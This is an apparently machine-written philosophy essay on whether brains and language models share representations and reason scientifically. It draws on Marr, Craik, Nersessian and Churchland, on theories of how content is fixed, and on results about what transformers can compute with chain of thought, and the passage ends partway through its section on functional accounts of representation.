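# Representation and scientific reasoning in brains and language models

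## Representation, scientific reasoning and the question at issue

Cognitive scientists explain much of what people and animals do by positing representations, which are internal states that stand for things, usually things outside the person or animal. Language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text, and philosophers now ask whether they too have representations. Some think that brains and language models both form and transform representations, that this similarity matters more than the difference between neurons and chips, and that it explains how either can reason scientifically. Critics reject different parts of this view, and the two sides often misunderstand each other because "representation" and "reasoning" each have several meanings.

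### Three senses of "representation"

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a simple example of a mental representation. A pedestrian sees a cab approaching and steps out of its way, or hails it. The cab is in the street, but whatever guides the pedestrian's behaviour is inside the body, so a cognitive scientist posits an inner state that stands in for the cab. The physical state, such as a pattern of firing in the visual parts of the brain, is the vehicle. Its content is what it represents, that a cab is approaching, and this determines when the state is correct. Suppose the car is actually a private one in the same shade of yellow. The firing pattern may be the same as it would have been for a cab, but its content is false, so the pedestrian has misrepresented the street.

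It is hard to explain how a representation can be wrong. If a state represented whatever caused it, the pedestrian's state would mean "a cab or a yellow private car" and could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and theories of what determines a state's content differ largely in how they avoid it. Many theorists also require that something in the system use the state. A forester can tell a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses them as a record of age, so they represent nothing to the tree. A representation in this first, demanding sense is an internal state that stands for something, can be wrong about it, and plays its role in the system because of what it stands for.

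Engineers use the word "representation" more loosely. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that machine-learning practitioners often call any activation pattern (the numbers inside a network as it processes an input) a representation if it correlates with a feature of the input or mediates between layers. That usage does not require the network to rely on the pattern or the pattern to be capable of error. An engineer who reports that a model "represents" grammatical number may mean only that one can read grammatical number from its activations.

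Philosophers of science also speak of representation when people use one thing to learn about another. A city map represents a city, and the equations of the pendulum represent swinging bobs. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, takes the word "model" at face value and asks what a language model represents in this sense. He argues that similarity alone gives no clear answer, because a trained model resembles a mix of grammar, facts, anecdotes and its makers' design aims. Users' intentions alone don't settle the question either, since someone who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Misuse makes sense if norms of appropriate use determine what a model represents, and Ruyant concludes that language models represent a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions that their makers construct. When a model completes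 "Venus is a" with "planet", the output stands for an English word, not directly for a kind of astronomical body.

That conclusion is about what people can properly use a language model for. It doesn't settle whether the model represents Venus in the demanding sense, that is, whether some state inside the model stands for Venus and guides what the model writes.

### What a system does and what it is built from

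The idea that neurons and chips could share representations rests on a distinction between three levels of understanding, which the vision scientist David Marr made famous. Marr (1982) explains the levels in *The Philosophy and the Approach* using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the task, which covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a refund should cancel a purchase. These conditions mathematically define addition. The next level is the algorithm and the representation it works on. A register typically uses Arabic numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the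 implementation, the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors, and Marr mentions a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that plays noughts and crosses using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. But he thought hardware mattered. A conventional computer has about as many connections as gates, whereas a brain has something like ten thousand times more connections than nerve cells, so the two suit different styles of algorithm. The choice of representation also affects how easy an operation is. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, 100101 or XXXVII, and multiplication is easy in the first two notations but hard in Roman numerals. Two systems can therefore perform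 the same task while representing its subject matter quite differently, even on identical hardware.

The philosophical counterpart of Marr's separation is multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different things can realize the same mental kind. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, which humans have because of the hippocampus and bees have because of the mushroom bodies, a quite different set of structures. Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against theorists who identified each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents his argument, its two premises are that some mental kinds can have physically distinct realizers, and that a kind that can have distinct realizers is not identical with any one of them. The argument is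 valid, and it helped make the case for functionalism, the view that a state is pain, or a memory, because of its typical causes and effects.

Critics dispute the first premise. In one well-known experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could still see to some extent, which seems to show that a different kind of brain tissue can realize vision. In Polger's account, critics reply that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the case may show the same kind of realizer in an unusual place.

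If Putnam was right, silicon systems could remember or represent, but his argument gives no reason to think that any particular one does.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a 2020 model whose dimensions Ruyant reports, has about fifty thousand different tokens, more than ten thousand numbers in each vector and about a hundred layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". Another network in the layer then transforms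 each vector separately. The vectors at any stage are the model's activations, and they are the candidates for vehicles of representation.

After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given those before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

To write a text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and code. Developers then post-train the model on example answers and on human rankings of its answers. For the newer "reasoning models", they also add rewards for verifiably correct solutions, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes.

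Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the practice began in 2022 as a prompting trick, and developers have trained models to do it unprompted since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The text helps models answer, but it may be a poor record of how they reached the answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the chain had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right.

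A system's training objective does not fully describe what the system learned to do to meet it, and post-training adds further objectives. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Finding out what a model does requires examining its internal workings.

Researchers have two main tools for testing whether a model represents a feature such as grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. To test whether the model represents the subject as plural, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a feature, here singular or plural, from the activations at some layer. If the probe succeeds on sentences outside its training set, the activations carry the information,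 but the model might never use it. So the researcher also makes a causal intervention, removing the number information while leaving the rest alone as far as possible, and checks whether the verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. Experimenters have done this, and agreement became less accurate.

Researchers can use the same tools to look for misrepresentation. Suppose the subject is singular, the model writes a plural verb, and the probe's output is "plural". If shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model went wrong because an internal state was wrong. Millière and Buckner stress that this evidence is limited. The experiment shows that a state causes behaviour, but calling the state *incorrect* presupposes a theory of what it was supposed to indicate.

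### Scientific reasoning as five activities

*Watson & Holmes* (2026) reviews the traditional division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction as background to a test of human and machine reasoning. Deduction follows established logical patterns, and induction generalises from observations. Abduction, which Charles Sanders Peirce added in the nineteenth century, is roughly the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. Dividing reasoning by activity is more useful for judging whether a system reasons scientifically, and the work that led from Kepler to Newton involved five such activities.

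Scientists notice anomalies. Johannes Kepler had inherited Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, and according to the website Kepler's Discovery, one of Kepler's models differed from them by at most eight arcminutes, or eight sixtieths of a degree. Ptolemy had claimed no accuracy finer than ten arcminutes, but Kepler trusted Brahe's measurements and took the discrepancy as the key to reforming astronomy.

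Scientists form hypotheses. Kepler replaced the circular orbit with an ellipse that has the sun at one focus, and proposed that a planet moves more slowly the farther it is from the sun. In a 1619 passage quoted in Wisdom Homeschooling's *Brahe and Kepler*, he also called the sun "the source of movement", so he was already looking for a physical cause. Newton formed a different kind of hypothesis in *Philosophiae naturalis principia mathematica*. He imagined a projectile that flies fast enough to circle the earth without landing, and suggested that gravity might hold the moon in its orbit in the same way.

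Scientists derive consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton* recounts that in the 1660s Newton noticed a connection between an inverse-square relation and Kepler's rule that the square of a planet's period varies as the cube of its mean distance from the sun. A body in a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates towards the centre at a = 4π²r/T². By Kepler's rule, T² = kr³ for some constant k. Substituting gives a = 4π²/(kr²), so the acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

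Scientists design tests. If the moon is about sixty earth radii away and gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the earth's centre, the moon should accelerate towards the earth at 1/3600 of the rate of a falling stone, or about 2.7 millimetres per second squared. The moon's acceleration can also be calculated independently from its distance and the time it takes to orbit, and the two values agree. The skill in designing this test is recognising that a stone and the moon bear on the same hypothesis.

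They also revise beliefs, often slowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton's theory of gravity remained in dispute for most of the eighteenth century, especially because it offered no mechanism. Einstein's theory eventually replaced it.

A person can predict something accurately without being able to explain it. *Johannes Kepler* (2008), in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, estimates that Kepler made astronomy nearly a hundred times more accurate, and he did so without Newton's law of gravitation. Excellent predictions of a planet's position are therefore weak evidence that the predictor, human or machine, has the law that explains the planet's path.

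### A claim in three parts

The view that likens brains to language models combines three claims:

1. Brains and language models both represent, in the demanding sense that includes use and the possibility of error.
2. The difference in implementation, neurons in one case and chips in the other, does not matter to whether or how they do so.
3. Representing explains scientific reasoning.

One can accept any of these claims and reject another. A functionalist may grant that silicon could represent and still deny that present language models do. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises this kind of doubt about the claim that brains and language models both represent. Language models are highly sophisticated, but they arose without anything like the perception, development or evolution through which animals are thought to have acquired representations. Their fluent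 output therefore does not settle whether their states have content.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) clearly states the optimistic view on implementation, which is that if AI systems succeed at science over a sustained period, the ability to reason about the universe may rest on "the structural properties of information and computation" and not on a uniquely biological faculty. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) finds that language models tend to process linguistic content differently from humans, and that they mostly learn and generalise less efficiently than people on reasoning tasks. In Marr's terms, though, this may be a difference of algorithm rather than implementation. It is evidence against a close likeness between brains and present models, but it does not show that silicon causes the difference.

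Similar performance does not establish the likeness either. MIT News reported in 2025 that Andrea de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko had found that the kinds of problem most demanding for people were also the most demanding for reasoning models. They left open whether the models represent information as the brain does.

The claim that representation explains scientific reasoning has a precedent. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held in 1976 that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action, as *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) notes. "Explains" could likewise mean that representations are necessary for science or that they are sufficient. Many critics would grant the first claim, which is modest. The second is much stronger, because it implies that a system with the right representations thereby has what it needs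 for science.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, criticize a view similar to the strong claim. On this view, understanding consists in having an internal model, a set of representations that tracks the objects in a domain and how they change (machine-learning papers call it a "world model"). One of their examples, taken from Karl Popper, is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain sharp frequencies. A student or a network could simulate the jumps faithfully, and might derive consequences from Bohr's hypothesis very well, using a model of the atom that doesn't include the anomaly that led him to form the hypothesis.

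## The view that representation is enough

The student who simulates Bohr's atom is given a finished model. Someone who thinks the right representations are enough for science can reply that Bohr had to build that model, and that he built it out of other representations. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how scientists get from old representations to new ones. Psychologists and philosophers have studied that question since the 1940s, first in humans and later in neural networks.

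### Small-scale models

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, began with prediction. An engineer can predict whether a bridge will hold a train without building the bridge. On Craik's analysis, the engineer translates the situation into words, numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into an expectation about the bridge.

Craik, a British psychologist, pointed out that some machines already worked this way. One was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers that produces oscillations of several frequencies and adds them:

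h(t) = A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + …

Here h(t) is the height of the water above or below its average at time t, and each oscillation has its own size A, frequency ω and phase φ. The machine's parts are related to one another as the components of the tide are, although the machine looks nothing like the sea. Craik said the two have a similar "relation-structure". This is now usually called structural correspondence, which means that relations among internal states match relations among the things they stand for, as with a map and a town.

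Craik conjectured that brains do the same. The senses turn outside events into patterns of nervous excitation, the patterns interact, and the outcome drives the muscles. An animal that carries a small-scale model of its surroundings can try out several actions in its head and perform only the best one. A brain may be a better modelling device than most because it only has to combine excitations. If someone stacks bricks to test whether the integers go on for ever, the bricks will fall down, but a nervous system that is counting isn't limited by such accidents. Craik offered this as a hypothesis and called the physiological evidence for it scanty.

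The tide predictor shows how a physical device can derive consequences by having the right structure, whatever it is made of. But deriving consequences is only a small part of science. People had worked out that a tide is a sum of periodic terms, taken the frequencies from astronomy, and fitted the sizes and phases to harbour records. The machine could not have done any of this, or noticed if its forecasts were wrong.

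### How physicists build new models

Nancy Nersessian, who studies physicists' thinking through their notebooks, letters and publications, used Craik's idea to explain where new models come from. In *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science* (2002), she argues that analogy, drawing and thought experiment are forms of "model-based reasoning". The scientist builds a model that satisfies some known constraints, works out what it implies, compares the result with the problem, and modifies the model. Philosophers had often left the invention of hypotheses unexplained because they equated reasoning with argument, which left out reasoning with models.

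Her main example is James Clerk Maxwell's work on electromagnetism. Maxwell looked for an analogy in continuum mechanics, the physics of fluids and elastic solids, but found none ready-made. So he built one, a medium full of spinning vortices. Neighbouring vortices that spin in the same direction rub against each other where they meet. To solve this, Maxwell borrowed the idle wheel from machinery, where it sits between two gears and lets both turn the same way. This hybrid of fluid and machine existed nowhere in nature, but it fitted the facts of electromagnetic induction, and Maxwell used it to derive a mathematical account of the field.

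Nersessian argues that such borrowing can produce something new through generic abstraction. Any triangle a person draws has particular angles, but the person can treat them as unspecified. Similarly, Newton could treat a planet and a projectile as point masses, ignoring everything about them that didn't affect their motion, so that one law could cover both. The test of gravity required this step from stone to moon, which on Nersessian's account is an operation on a representation.

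There is experimental evidence that people use models of this kind to reason. Nersessian cites a study by Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner in which some people thought of electricity as flowing water and others as a teeming crowd. The two groups drew different conclusions about electrical problems, and the researchers could trace particular conclusions, including wrong ones, to the analogy. The errors are the strongest evidence, because if people had reached their answers by other means and used the analogy only to describe them, there would be little reason for its flaws to appear in the answers.

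Nersessian's account supports the claim that representation is enough less than it seems to. She assumes that model-based reasoning generates new concepts and asks how it does so, but concedes that little is known about the processes that construct and run mental models. She also counts sketches and diagrams as part of the thinking, and holds that internal models draw on the systems used for perception and movement. A system trained only on text would have to do the same reasoning by other means.

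### Theories in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a mechanism for neural networks. If a network has n units in a middle layer, each input produces n activation levels, which define a point in an n-dimensional space. Training moves these points so that similar things lie close together. *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera* (Isaac, 2014) describes one of Churchland's favourite cases, a network that Garrison Cottrell trained to reproduce pictures of faces. Although nobody labelled the faces, after training, male and female faces occupied separate regions of the middle layer's space, and pictures of the same person lay together.

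Churchland took a scientific theory to be a structure of this sort rather than a set of sentences, so a scientist who has mastered a theory may be unable to put all of it into words. McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, describes what this implies for explanation. A region of activation space has a typical point, or prototype, and a person understands a phenomenon when it activates the right prototype. A biologist who recognises some squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA thereby understands why they play no central part in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. On this view, explaining and recognising are the same kind of achievement, which would account for why understanding so often arrives all at once.

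This view makes explanation too easy. An astronomer brought up on Ptolemy who sees Mars move backwards among the stars will recognise an epicycle, a small circle riding on a larger one, and feel they understand the motion. Churchland saw the need for standards and required that the activated prototype be rich, that the input activate it without much ambiguity, that it be the correct one among the available alternatives, and that it belong to the most unified set of prototypes possible. The demand for unity does count against Ptolemy, but applying it requires comparing whole theories, which one cannot do just by recognising a prototype.

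Churchland's account of theory change has the same strength and the same gap. Training changes a network's connections slowly, but scientific revolutions can be sudden. Churchland preferred to explain these sudden changes as scientists reusing concepts they already have. Christiaan Huygens already understood sound as waves, and came to see light as a wave too. According to Churchland, Newton did something similar when he applied what he knew about falling apples to the moon. Kepler's use of the ellipse for Mars's orbit also fits, since Greek geometers had studied the curve long before.

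But scientists also redeploy concepts badly. The young Kepler, for example, wrongly explained the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids inside one another, which also applied old geometry to a new subject. McCauley objects that Churchland describes what redeployment achieves without explaining how a scientist comes to think of light in terms of sound, or recognises that the two are alike.

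Churchland's later book, *Plato's Camera*, suggests that he thought science involves more than a theory's structure. According to Isaac, Churchland holds that a conceptual framework is scientific because people assess it by how often the expectations it produces agree with what they then observe. The book also gives a large role to language and institutions, which let one generation store and correct what another has learned. A defender of the view that representation is enough can say that assessment is another transformation of representations, but it is at least a special one, because its outcome depends on what happens next in the world.

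Reviewers also doubted that activation spaces could hold everything a scientist has to know. A review of *Plato's Camera* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of remembering three red tomatoes that smashed on the kitchen floor. This memory links a colour, a kind, a number and a place, and it stays distinct from other memories, so it is not a region in a space of colours or of vegetables. Kepler likewise needed to remember particular positions that Brahe had recorded on particular nights, as well as having a general sense of how planets move. Networks may well be able to store such facts, but Churchland's account of slowly learned maps does not explain how.

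### Learned intuition as the core of science

The essay *Reasoning was not made for Deduction* (2026) revives much of this picture for language models but puts learning at the centre. Its main term is "attunement", the process by which a mind or network adapts to its environment and gains an intuition that goes beyond the data. The essay argues that deduction matters because it supplies more material to learn from. By working through the consequences of an equation, a physicist gains experience of situations that would be slow or expensive to set up. Einstein's thought experiments, such as the falling elevator, were simulations of this kind, and they let him develop general relativity with hardly any new observations.

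On this view, science is a cycle. People attune to some phenomena, extract a formalism from the resulting intuition, run the formalism to generate new data, and attune to that data. Running a formalism differs from daydreaming, which also generates experience, because the formalism constrains the output and was itself constrained by earlier contact with the world. The essay applies the same account to a language model's chain of thought. The model writes text, learns from it within the conversation, and answers from an improved intuition, so the chain can help even when it is not a valid argument.

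If this is right, language models already have the capacity that matters most, because they have attuned to the world through text. The essay cites convergence as evidence: separately trained networks develop many of the same internal features, and blind and sighted people arrive at the same picture of space. Convergence does suggest that learners pick up structure that is really in the data, but it is weaker evidence about science, where the important step is often one that almost nobody else took. The essay also concedes that extracting a formalism from an intuition is the least understood step in the cycle. This is the step from anticipating where Mars will be to writing down a law, and it is where the resemblance between people and networks is in doubt.

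### The parity argument

Matthew Brown, a philosopher and former student of Churchland's, applies his teacher's view to language models in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026). He argues that if Churchland was right, reasoning is the transformation of vectors in an activation space, and the space itself is the model of the world. This is his reply to critics, who often say that language models cannot reason, because reasoning is an orderly process in sentences, and cannot know things, because they lack a model of the world. He thinks the differences between modern networks and those of the 1980s do not matter to the philosophy.

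Brown's reply relies on Churchland's identities. A more general version, which Craik or Nersessian could supply with different details, goes like this:

1. To reason scientifically is to build representations of some domain and transform them in suitable ways, such as simulation, analogy and abstraction.
2. Whether a state represents something depends on its causes, its relations to other states and its uses, and not on its material.
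3. Trained language models have states with the right causes, relations and uses, concerning domains that science studies.
4. Language models build and transform those states in the suitable ways.

Therefore language models reason scientifically, in the same sense as people do.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Defenders of substrate accounts of representation reject premise 2, because they think a system's material or fine physical organisation partly determines whether or how it represents. Defenders of functional accounts accept premise 2 but disagree about which causes and uses count. Those who think representation requires a history of perception or natural selection will probably reject premise 3 for present models. Those who think language models only complete patterns also reject premise 3, but because they think the models continue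 texts plausibly without an internal model of what the texts describe.

Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they think that representations explain little or nothing, even in human beings, and so science cannot consist in building them. Others accept that scientists build representations but reject the premise because scientists also run experiments and hold one another to standards. Someone could also accept the first three premises and reject premise 4. Lappin's finding that language models mostly generalise less efficiently than people on reasoning tasks gives some reason to reject it, because a system may represent a domain well and still use its representations badly.

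Brown himself notes a weakness that bears on premise 3. Churchland's networks mostly took in images or sounds, whereas a language model learns about the world indirectly, through language, which Churchland thought was a poor way to represent it.

### What a network could represent

It is tempting to support premises 3 and 4 with mathematics. If a large enough network can represent anything, it can surely represent what a physicist represents. The result that people usually have in mind is the universal approximation theorem. In one standard form, it concerns networks with a single hidden layer whose units apply a continuous function σ that is not a polynomial. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is some number of units N, and some choice of the weights a, w and b, such that for every x in the region

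|f(x) − (a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N))| < ε

The universal approximation theorem implies that for any continuous path of Mars across the sky between 1600 and 1650, some neural network reproduces it to within a tenth of an arcminute. The theorem does not give the size of the network or a way to find its weights. An astronomer would have only a finite list of observations, and infinitely many functions pass through those. The theorem also does not constrain the network's output for 1651, which is outside the interval. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, as Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, but that does not mean polynomials can do astronomy.

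In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) argues that flexibility is necessary but not sufficient for general reasoning, since networks trained on video or games are also flexible but have not learned to reason across many domains as language models have. He attributes the difference to the format of the data. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up a couple of hundred bits, while fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about twelve million, most of them about irrelevant details. Language makes inference manageable by leaving those details out. If Rothschild is right, the success of language models supports the idea that good representations make reasoning possible. But people had already built many of those representations into language, and building them is a large part of what premise 1 counts as science.

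### Fixed depth and intermediate steps

The universal approximation theorem applies to inputs of a fixed size. Texts vary in length, and other results describe limits on what a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute on inputs of varying length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so although it can perform many operations in parallel within a layer, the number it can perform one after another does not increase with the length of the prompt.

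Computer scientists describe this limit with the class TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input grows, their size grows only polynomially, and their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY (whether most of the inputs are 1). According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), earlier work had shown that standard transformers that answer directly compute only functions in TC⁰. The paper gives the example of composing permutations of five things. For instance, a prompt might describe a thousand shuffles of five cups and ask where each cup ends up. Researchers widely conjecture, but have not proved, that this problem is outside TC⁰ when there can be any number of shuffles.

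A model that can write before it answers can get around the limit. It writes down the order of the cups after the first shuffle, reads that back, writes the order after the second, and so on. Each step is easy, and the text carries the result to the next. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much a transformer gains from a given number of intermediate tokens. The table combines its results with the unbounded case from *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

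| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Nothing outside L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language (any pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check, including the cups), but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
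| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unbounded | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The proof for Turing machines shows how to run one inside a transformer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, moving its head one square at a time. Each token the transformer outputs records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the head's current position. It can then find the last symbol written there and compute the next step.

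These results rest on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the network's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, so longer inputs get slightly more exact arithmetic. For the positive results, they also assume attention that can concentrate entirely on the highest-scoring tokens and a slightly generalised form of normalisation, the rescaling of vectors between layers. The exact limits on what transformers can compute depend on such choices. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* shows that transformers with polynomially many steps can reach P/poly, a class larger than P, if their weights can differ for each input length. The extra steps also do not have to be in words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses "looped" transformers, which pass their activations through the same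 layers repeatedly and can match a deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations.

Craik noticed something similar about people, who can do calculations on paper that they could not do in their heads. A transformer's fixed number of layers is therefore a poor objection to the parity argument, since a model can escape that limit by writing out its work, and people need paper for some problems too. But the results do not establish premise 4 either. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training cannot make a model compute a function that no setting of its weights computes, and that even when such a setting exists, training may never find it. The theorems also do not address whether an actual model's chain of thought reflects the computation behind its answer.

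### The lookup table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table that its programmers wrote in advance. This is an extreme case of capacity without reasoning. The machine would behave as well as a person, but the intelligence would belong to the programmers. Such a table can encode any function from prompts to answers, including the one a brilliant physicist would compute, so if the ability to encode the right function were enough to make something a scientist, the table would be one.

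Nobody could build it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exactly 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³

which is about a hundred trillion entries for every atom in the observable universe, on the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms. Almost all of these prompts are gibberish, so a critic may say that the table could be far smaller. Suppose, then, that only ten tokens could sensibly come at each position. That still leaves 10²⁰ prompts. Rothschild reports that leading models have billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens. Even ten trillion tokens of training text contain at most ten trillion stretches of 20 tokens, one for every ten million entries in the reduced table. Prompts are often much longer than 20 tokens, too. A model that answers new prompts well therefore cannot be retrieving stored answers to them. It must compress, which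 is to say that it must handle many prompts with the same machinery.

That rules out the table but leaves many alternatives. Ptolemy's circles and Kepler's ellipses both compress a long list of planetary positions into a few numbers, but they represent the solar system very differently. A language model might compress physics problems by learning the laws or a patchwork of rules that each work for one familiar type of problem. One network trained on orbits predicted them accurately without learning Newton's law. Which solution a learner finds depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of function it tends to learn when many fit its limited data.

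Extra capacity can even prevent a network from generalising. McCauley reports that Churchland drew this lesson from the small networks of the 1980s. A network with more hidden units than it needed could handle its training examples through a series of ad hoc solutions, so it never found a response that would carry over to new ones. Churchland thought this explained why scientists are right to value simple theories. The lesson does not apply directly to today's enormous networks, which often generalise well, and *Reasoning was not made for Deduction* notes that classical learning theory failed to anticipate their success. Still, how much a network could represent is a poor guide to what it has learned.

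### Learned representations

A defender of the parity argument can accept all this, because the argument does not depend on representational capacity alone, meaning the range of functions or states of affairs that a system could encode, whether or not it has learned to. Premises 3 and 4 are about what trained models have learned to encode and what they do with it. Churchland was also interested in what the face network had learned. Training had separated the faces into meaningful regions, although the same units with random weights would have had just as much capacity. This happened because the network's middle layer was narrower than its input, so it could not simply copy the pictures and had to encode patterns in them.

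This reply makes premises 3 and 4 empirical claims about particular models and domains, which researchers have to support with probes and causal interventions. Evidence that a network represents a board game would not show that the same network represents electromagnetism.

The reply also raises a difficulty for the idea that representation is enough, one that comes from Churchland's own work. As McCauley explains, Churchland thought that two networks could divide up their activation spaces in almost the same way and still learn differently from new inputs, because their underlying weights differed. The divisions predict what a network will do in the short term, but predicting how its concepts will change requires knowing the weights. So a network could have all the concepts of electricity that Maxwell had in 1860, be given the same evidence, and never build the vortex model. Anyone who thinks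 representation is enough for science must either count a system's dispositions to learn as part of what it represents, which uses the word much more broadly than usual, or concede that discovery also depends on something else.

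## Functional accounts of representation

Premise 2 of the parity argument was that a state represents something because of its causes, relations to other states and uses, not because of its material. Functional accounts of representation specify which causes, relations and uses count. Their conditions don't require neurons or silicon, so one can apply them to a frog, a rat or a language model.

Millière and Buckner find that functional theories of representation have converged on two conditions. A state must carry information about the feature it represents, and the system must use that information. Neither condition explains how the state could be wrong, and the theories differ mainly in what they add to explain error.

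### Information and use

A state carries information about a feature if knowing the state reduces one's uncertainty about the feature. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(R; z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

Here H(z) is the entropy of the feature z, which measures uncertainty in bits, and H(z | R) is the entropy that remains once one knows the state R. Suppose half the sentences that a model reads have a singular subject and half have a plural one. Someone guessing whether the next subject is singular or plural starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a state inside the model lets them guess correctly nine times in ten for both kinds of subject, about 0.47 bits remain, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about grammatical number.

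Representing something must involve more than carrying information about it. Mutual information is symmetric, so if smoke carries information about fire, fire carries just as much about smoke. It is also very common. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets but also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. For a driver who steers by it, the map represents the streets but not the ink, because nothing the driver does depends on what the map indicates about ink. Using the map isn't enough either, since someone could soak up spilled milk with it without using the information it carries.

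The use condition therefore requires that the state affect behaviour in a way that makes sense given its content. Yetman adds that the behaviour should be robust, meaning that it survives small changes in circumstances. For example, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. One could explain each route separately by listing nerve signals and muscle movements, but a state that stands for the feeder's location would explain them all.

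### How a state can be wrong

A frog snaps at passing flies. Suppose a neural state triggers the snap, and that flies usually cause this state but bees sometimes do. The state carries information about flies, and the frog uses it. But the state more reliably indicates that either a fly or a bee is present. If its content were whatever it indicates most reliably, it would mean "fly or bee", and a frog that snapped at a bee would have made no mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, and the use condition doesn't solve it, because the frog uses the state in the same way in both cases.

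Fred Dretske's solution was to tie content to a period of learning. On his view, as described in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), a state represents what it carried information about at the end of that period. If only flies caused the state at that point, the state is false when a bee later causes it. This account requires learning to have a definite end, and it fails if bees also caused the state before then.

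Ruth Millikan used natural selection to explain function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts spread as a result of pumping blood, and a diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function. Likewise, if the frog's ancestors survived because the state led them to flies, the state has the function of occurring when there is a fly, even though it sometimes fails. Philosophers call theories that derive content from function teleosemantic.

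Nicholas Shea extends the idea beyond evolution. In Shea's account, representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in internal processes in the service of some task. A system's tasks are the outcomes that some process has stabilised. Natural selection is one such process, and learning from feedback is another. If an outcome reinforces the behaviour that produced it, that outcome becomes the behaviour's goal. Learning matters here because language models learn but don't reproduce.

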